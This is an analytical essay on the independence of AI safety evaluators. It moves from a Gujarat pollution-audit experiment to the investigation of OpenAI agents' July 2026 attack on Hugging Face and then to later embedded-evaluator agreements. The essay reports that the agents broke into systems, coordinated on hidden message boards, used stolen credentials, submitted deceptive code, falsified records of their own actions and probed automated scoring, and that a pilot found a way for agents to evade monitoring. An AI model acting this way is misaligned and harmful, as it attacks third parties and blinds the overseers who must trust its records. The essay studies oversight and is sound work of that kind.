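Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 extra per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The state's regulator was convinced, and J-PAL reports that in 2015 the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

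India's government has since included random assignment in national rules, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules have gaps on authority and transparency that could still undermine auditors' credibility. The original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might shrink over time if the people doing the backchecks began colluding with the auditors.

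### What carries over to AI evaluations

The most useful finding for AI is that the same firms reported differently under different arrangements. Replacing an evaluator with a more honest one may therefore matter less than changing whom evaluators have to please. But the 80% fall in false reports does not show how much AI evaluations would improve. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented readings. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this, so there may be less bias to remove.

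Gujarat's lesson about the size of the fee applies well to AI evaluations. Plants there paid too little for a proper audit, much as SecureBio got too little time to test OpenAI's Astra. A fund that chooses the tester would therefore also have to pay for enough testing and secure enough access.

Backchecks are harder to copy. Pollution has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and a second team can return to the same pipe ten days later. Some AI tests are almost as easy to repeat. In the hypothetical hospital example, a second evaluator could run the same 100 attacks on the same version of the model and add some of its own. If 5 attacks succeeded for the second evaluator and 2 for the first, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the fund would need more attacks or a comparison over many evaluations. Gujarat's bonus likewise depended on an average over several pollutants, not on one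 reading.

Many important claims about AI safety have no agreed measure. If one evaluator concludes that a developer would notice if its model were secretly working against it, a second evaluator can examine the same evidence and disagree, but that is also a judgement. A backcheck, by contrast, came close to directly measuring what the first auditor should have found. Paying evaluators for matching the second opinion would reward them for thinking like whoever does the checking. In a small field whose members already share many assumptions, that could make reports agree more without making them more accurate.

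For such claims, a fund could still choose and pay the evaluators, but there is little evidence from Gujarat on how much this would help without backchecks. Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because a rating is a judgement about the future that may take years to prove right or wrong. S&P's ratings rose after a change in who paid, with no new system of checks, so it's plausible that payment also affects judgements about AI. It's less certain that having someone other than developers pay would undo the effect, because evaluators would still depend on developers for access.

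Gujarat's auditors depended less on the plants in this respect because they could bring their own instruments. But they arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment harder on the day. A developer could similarly give the evaluator a version of a model with stronger safeguards than the one it later sells. The closest equivalent of an unannounced backcheck would be for someone else to repeat the tests on the released model as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer. This wouldn't work for the developer's internal systems or for models it never releases.

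Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while some AI evaluations may have only one or two suitable evaluators. The plants cut their pollution most where a bad report was likely to bring a penalty. A more accurate AI evaluation would help the hospital decide what to buy, but it might not make the developer improve the model unless customers or regulators acted on it.

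Researchers could test some of this directly by planting flaws in models and comparing evaluators that the developer chose with evaluators that someone else assigned. If the first group passed 60% of the flawed models and the second group 20%, as in the earlier hospital example, each group would need to examine about 23 flawed models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 30% and 20%, each group would need almost 300.

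## What disclosure could and could not repair in the Hugging Face investigation

Until someone runs such an experiment, readers have to judge commissioned evaluations partly by what the evaluators disclose. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research investigate. The three described the terms of their investigation in unusual detail, so it's possible to check how much each disclosure helps a reader.

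Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, disclosed that:

- OpenAI paid them nothing, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for its models.
- They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits.
- OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add.
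- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms.
- After OpenAI commented on the text, they made corrections and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.
- They relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse the evidence.
- Concern about relations with AI companies affected some of their judgement calls.

That is much more than Staufer and colleagues had found in earlier reports by outside evaluators.

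### The dates and the questions

Readers can limit each finding to that period, or more precisely to 7 to 13 July, since almost all the transcripts came from that week, but they can't work out what happened on the other days. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, says OpenAI's own report touched on the whole two months, though in less depth. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so for most of the two months the public depends largely on OpenAI's account.

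Events on the excluded days may also have affected the evidence from the main week. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that any such changes had materially altered the copy, but they had no transcripts from those days and couldn't rule it out.

The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked. A hospital deciding whether to use an OpenAI model would want to know all of this.

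The question about a broader pattern became more important in September, when *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described how OpenAI's agents had also used a largely dormant programming site as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. The company said that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents.

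A careful reader of the August report would have known that the question was open. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that several researchers had told them the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. But readers can't judge from a list of excluded questions how serious the answers are.

Readers can correct for some smaller gaps with arithmetic. The investigators counted about 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same software. If so, the software carried at most about 74,000 unauthorised messages and files (70,000 divided by 0.95). Readers can make this correction because OpenAI estimated the size of the gap, but the investigators did not check that estimate carefully.

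### The free credits and the model that read the transcripts

The $400,000 figure is more detail than METR gives about its free model use in general, but readers still can't use it to work out how much to correct for bias. The investigators spent the credits on this incident and kept none, so the credits were less of an inducement than a fee of the same size would have been.

The credits matter more because the investigators needed them to process about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a small chunk of text). OpenAI also controlled how fast they could process the transcripts, and raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

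The credits paid for agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. This disclosure helps readers more than the dollar figure does, because Wijk and colleagues also explained which errors to expect. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warned that its summaries might make the agents look less deceptive, more capable or better coordinated than they were. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told reporters the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express.

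For a few findings, readers can also judge the size of the error. An automated search found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The investigators then found cases that the search had missed, so 7% is best read as a minimum. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in such tampering, but some earlier estimates that used broader criteria were around 50%, so readers can see how much the figure depends on the definition.

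The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected it. Readers can't correct for that possibility by discounting the findings, because if the model hid the worst passages, the findings would leave them out. Somebody would have to analyse the transcripts again with a different model, and the public doesn't have the transcripts.

### What the redaction summary statement promises

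When OpenAI wanted to remove something, it and the investigators tried to agree on how to tell readers what kind of information was missing. The redaction summary statement at the top of the report covers anything they could not agree on how to describe. In it, the investigators state that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions".

If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe it, the investigators could not honestly have made that statement. Readers would then have known that the report had a serious gap, though not what was missing. Without such a statement, readers could not have noticed a redaction that left no trace in the text.

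Despite this promise, the noted redactions may still be important. One removed some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. That context might have helped readers judge whether OpenAI's other models were likely to behave the same way. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases, so readers can at least give those less weight.

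The statement also covers only information the investigators had seen, since OpenAI had no need to redact what it never showed them. The investigators themselves decided what counted as important, and they said other considerations were affecting their judgement.

### The influence that the investigators admitted

Wijk and colleagues write that two considerations, given in the report's fifth footnote, "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions on the agreed questions. One was METR's need for good relations with companies, a need that had also influenced its Frontier Risk Report. The other was that a damaging report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents.

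The worry about discouraging other developers differs from the wish to keep one's own access. An investigator who never expected to work with OpenAI again might still soften a sentence so that other developers would be willing to invite investigators. This motive would last as long as developers could refuse access, even if a common fund paid the investigators.

The footnote helps readers partly correct for bias. Both motives favour OpenAI, and the investigators say the effect was on how the report was written and negotiated. Readers therefore have good reason to discount the praise, such as the description of the exercise as "an excellent precedent", but much less reason to discount findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack. Readers who think METR's concern with catastrophic risk inclines it towards alarm would need to correct for that separately.

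It's harder to say how much readers should discount the report. The investigators vouch for what they wrote, but that doesn't show readers what they left out or phrased more gently. Some of the edits to emphasis and tone may have improved the report by correcting real mistakes that OpenAI's staff pointed out, while others may have been concessions. Readers would need to see the earlier text to tell which were which.

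The investigators gave OpenAI private drafts of their report before publishing it. A regulator with the power to obtain those drafts could compare them with the published version to see what changed after OpenAI commented. Some changes might instead reflect new evidence that the investigators added between versions, but the comparison would still reveal far more than the footnote can.

### What the return visits repaired

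OpenAI first planned to have the investigators on site for only two days, ending on 31 July. It then invited them back twice in August, and the additional access fixed problems that they could otherwise only have disclosed.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way overrepresents agents that took part in the attack, so it is a poor guide to what the rest were doing. After the investigators noted in their second report that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had found this larger set with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

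The investigators then tested how complete the new collection was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board that week. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity itself.

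If the work had ended on 31 July, the investigators could have disclosed that OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts. Readers would have known to be wary, but would not have learned what the other thousand contained. The investigators were also misreading some of what they had. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of some project. They then learned it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had organised much of the others' work.

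The return visits left other limits in place. The dates stayed the same, and OpenAI kept its right to redact. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search the systems themselves. They also could not repeat some earlier experiments on the fuller set of transcripts.

The investigators also never got to use the unreleased model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators able to read what the model had done and unable to test whether it would do the same in different circumstances.

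### Whether to accept such terms

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that Wildeford compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is fair about the time, since six days was too short for three people to read the transcripts themselves. But it overstates the loss of records, because OpenAI eventually shared most of the relevant ones for the main week. The destroyed wreckage is more like the unreleased model, although OpenAI had locked that model away rather than destroyed it.

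David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing their access. He wanted "dozens of properly independent people" to investigate, with as much time and access as they needed. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that he was deeply concerned about the limited scope.

Evaluators also have reason to refuse terms like these. OpenAI could tell the public that outsiders had investigated, while keeping control over the dates and much of the text. It had already announced that it would work with METR, so a public refusal would have embarrassed it and might have won better terms. Disclosure does little to answer this objection, because few of the many people who hear about an independent investigation will read its footnotes.

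But refusing could easily have left the public with less information. Nolan points out that no American law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and an OpenAI spokesperson stressed that the company had invited the researchers in. The researchers arrived while OpenAI's inquiry was still under way and could ask for more data as its staff learned what had happened.

The investigation also changed the public account of the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported, based on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scoring worked. Outsiders working under OpenAI's terms could still reach a conclusion that differed from the company's first explanation.

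The report is much better evidence of what the agents did in that one week than the developer's word alone. But it is not evidence that OpenAI has dealt with the problem, because the terms excluded that question.

METR had called for much more. In late July, around the time it agreed to OpenAI's terms, it urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. These investigations would look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. The table compares the access METR wanted, as The Decoder describes it, with what the investigators got.

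| Access METR called for | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
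| Removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | Outside the agreed questions |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. That is a good defence of the August report as a first step. Later steps would need access to the model and its training data, and better disclosure about the first six days can't replace that access. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see.

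## What the embedded evaluation agreements of late 2026 change

Less than three weeks after the report on the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access than the attack's investigators had received. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues note that he promised a continuing arrangement. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges OpenAI's later agreements by that pledge.

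A weaker promise followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI said it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could satisfy that wording by letting an auditor read its documents for a week, whereas Altman's pledge concerned how much the outsiders could see.

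### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the terms of its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without asking first. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

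A pilot at OpenAI that summer shows why the right to question redactions matters. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether anything had been redacted. At Anthropic, METR can say that something was redacted and argue that it shouldn't have been.

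Excluding model architecture could still hide important information. Evaluators often study the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and a change in architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. A person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters, as CNA reports, that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR could object to such a redaction, but readers still wouldn't know what had changed.

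Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's access better than its independence, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

METR seems to have had some bargaining power. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. Amodei had already made his promise in public, and few other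 organisations had done embedded work before, so METR was in a better position than most evaluators would be.

### Permission to publish at the lower tiers

METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier will conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

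SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review.

It's reasonable for a company to give a new partner a small amount of secret material at first and see how the partner handles it. But SecureBio is now reviewing a company that will use the experience to decide whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier. A higher tier would be valuable to an organisation whose business is testing models. METR said the hope for continued access had influenced its own work, and the tier system adds a new form of that hope.

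Needing Anthropic's permission to publish can also distort the published record, even if every review is honest. Suppose evaluators in the lowest tier complete ten reviews, seven of them favourable. If Anthropic approves all seven but only one of the other three, 88% of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 70% of all ten. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused a review. A hospital could check for this distortion if Anthropic published the number of reviews it had refused.

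SecureBio's rule forbids redactions that hide unfavourable results, but a developer that can refuse publication can still hide those results.

### Accenture as evaluator and promoter

In September, Anthropic announced that it was working on an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. CNA reports that the planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR, so the evaluator's parent company benefits when customers trust the models.

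A limit on income from a single client would probably miss this conflict, because Accenture is so large that its business with Anthropic may be far below 10% or 15% of its fees. The conflict would be easier to catch by asking, as the SEC does, whether a relationship creates a mutual interest between auditor and client. For example, a consultant who had just advised a hospital to buy Anthropic's model would not want a colleague to report that attackers can easily trick it.

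Accenture could keep Faculty's testers apart from the staff who promote Anthropic's tools and pay them without regard to sales. Individual testers would then have less reason to be lenient, but the managers above both groups would still want both lines of business to succeed. The hospital can infer the likely direction of any bias if the promotional work is disclosed. A simpler option is for Anthropic to choose an evaluator that doesn't promote its products. Many security firms could do ordinary adversarial testing, so the shortage of experts is a weak excuse for not choosing one of them.

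### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The terms vary widely between evaluators.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, defined as a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

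Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Two months later, Apollo accepted less access than that and called the pilot an ambitious first step.

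OpenAI intends to have METR carry out two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it, subject to the agreed access and resources. The second assessment, which the two have agreed to only provisionally, would examine OpenAI's monitoring again. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) highlights a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

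Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices reviewing the company's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce wants to know how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. This is useful for outsiders to study because a developer can honestly report good results from poorly designed tests.

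Goodfire's staff, by contrast, will use the company's tools for analysing the inside of models to monitor OpenAI's training runs, find faults and improve alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. If Goodfire helps to repair a model and later assesses it, Goodfire will be judging its own repairs, which Kalkar and colleagues would forbid.

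### Whether OpenAI can veto findings

Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the "final say on much of what is being investigated". It also disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI, so its readers, like the hospital, have difficulty deciding how much to discount what they read.

The objection is fair about access. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. But this control does not mean that OpenAI can veto conclusions, at least in Apollo's case. According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

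OpenAI's control over evidence could still weaken a finding considerably. Suppose Apollo concludes that training did encourage subversion, and OpenAI redacts the training records that show it. Apollo can publish the conclusion and tell readers that evidence is missing, but readers would have to trust that the missing records support the conclusion. Those who already doubted Apollo would have little reason to change their minds.

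OpenAI has more control over what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a team repeated a safety test until the model passed, Apollo would have to find the failed runs in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

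Evaluators have good reason to check such remarks, because an engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information. But the company with the most to lose shouldn't be the main source of confirmation. An evaluator could instead check with a second employee, or publish the remark as unconfirmed and let OpenAI reply.

### Whether the agreements keep Altman's pledge

Several researchers thought the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked listeners to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

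Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, partly because he thought the evaluators were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to hire them. But he concluded that the agreements didn't meet the pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI had linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise, which suggested to him that the company was retreating to the weaker commitment. He hoped he was wrong and that the pilot would lead to something better.

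OpenAI had answered similar criticism ten days earlier, when spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Raila's points are fair reasons to start small, but they don't explain why evaluators can't read Slack. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, so the lack of a standard doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle.

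### Which sources of bias the contracts remove

The table lists the known terms for each evaluator. METR generally takes no money from AI companies, so its donors presumably pay for its work at both companies.

| Evaluator | Chosen by | Paid by | Scope | Power to block or redact | Known earlier ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Presumably METR's donors | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, but can't block findings | Free model use, earlier assessments |
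| SecureBio | Anthropic | Unknown | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic can refuse publication | Review of the previous report |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Unknown | Model tests, details unknown | Unknown | Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools |
| Apollo | OpenAI | Unknown | Four agreed claims | OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted and refuse to confirm staff remarks | Joint research, system card assessment |
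| Goodfire | OpenAI | Unknown | Monitoring and repairing training runs | Unknown | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| METR | OpenAI | Presumably METR's donors | One training run chosen by OpenAI, and probably its monitoring | Unknown | Free model use, earlier assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unknown | Unknown |

The contracts reduce bias most in editing. METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI both have stated rights to publish unfavourable conclusions and to tell readers about redactions. Those rights limit what the developer can do, whereas METR's earlier disclosure of OpenAI's power over METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report only warned readers that the power existed.

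Developers still choose their own evaluators, as they did for every evaluator in the table, and a company that wanted a lenient one could still have looked for it. OpenAI's choice of four organisations offers some protection, since Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour that arises during training and might catch each other's mistakes. But they will ask different questions and may study different models, so readers can't compare their results as directly as they could if both had run the same tests.

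The short contracts may add to the pressure on evaluators. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months, and OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. An evaluator that hopes to join the next phase has a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI now. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments mainly so that evaluators can keep up with changes in the models, but a long contract would also reduce this pressure if the developer couldn't easily end it.

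Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI is harder to classify. The two have jointly tested training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's system card. That experience makes Apollo better at the job, but it may also make Apollo slower to notice faults in methods it helped to study, since its new assessment covers records of OpenAI's training interventions. Apollo says in its announcement that the pilot "builds on" the joint work, so readers could easily take that work as a qualification and overlook that it might also be a conflict.

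According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's owners might consider a later offer, and bad relations with a possible buyer could cost them far more than any assessment fee. Readers can't usefully estimate the size of that incentive, so it would be better not to count Goodfire's work as an independent assessment.

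### Whether staff can speak freely to evaluators

An evaluator inside a company still depends on employees to explain what the records leave out. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and the dispute that followed was partly about how they had dealt with outside evaluators.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking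 too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outsiders. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

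The public evidence doesn't establish who is right. But both accounts involve contact with an outside safety organisation, and that alone would give an employee reason to be careful. The three researchers warned that their dismissal was already discouraging former colleagues from speaking. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its staff need to know exactly what they may tell an evaluator.

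Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI announced its plans for METR's new assessments about six weeks later, although on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

The approved list in Apollo's agreement gives the employees on it the assurance they need that they are allowed to talk, but it also limits what Apollo is likely to hear. Suppose ten engineers worked on a monitor and two of them know about a serious flaw. If OpenAI approved three of the ten at random, Apollo would have only a 53% chance of being able to speak to at least one who knew. Apollo could miss the flaw even if OpenAI hid nothing on purpose, and the chance of reaching someone who knew might be lower still if a manager chose the three most enthusiastic engineers.

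Apollo can suggest other people, but only if it knows whom to ask for. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who fears being fired for talking to evaluators will probably not make contact on those terms, so Apollo can't pass that person's warning on to readers.

The private interviews that METR proposed would deal with this problem better than disclosing in the final report that access to staff was limited. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. That is a better rule, but it will help only if employees believe they can tell METR something embarrassing without being punished.
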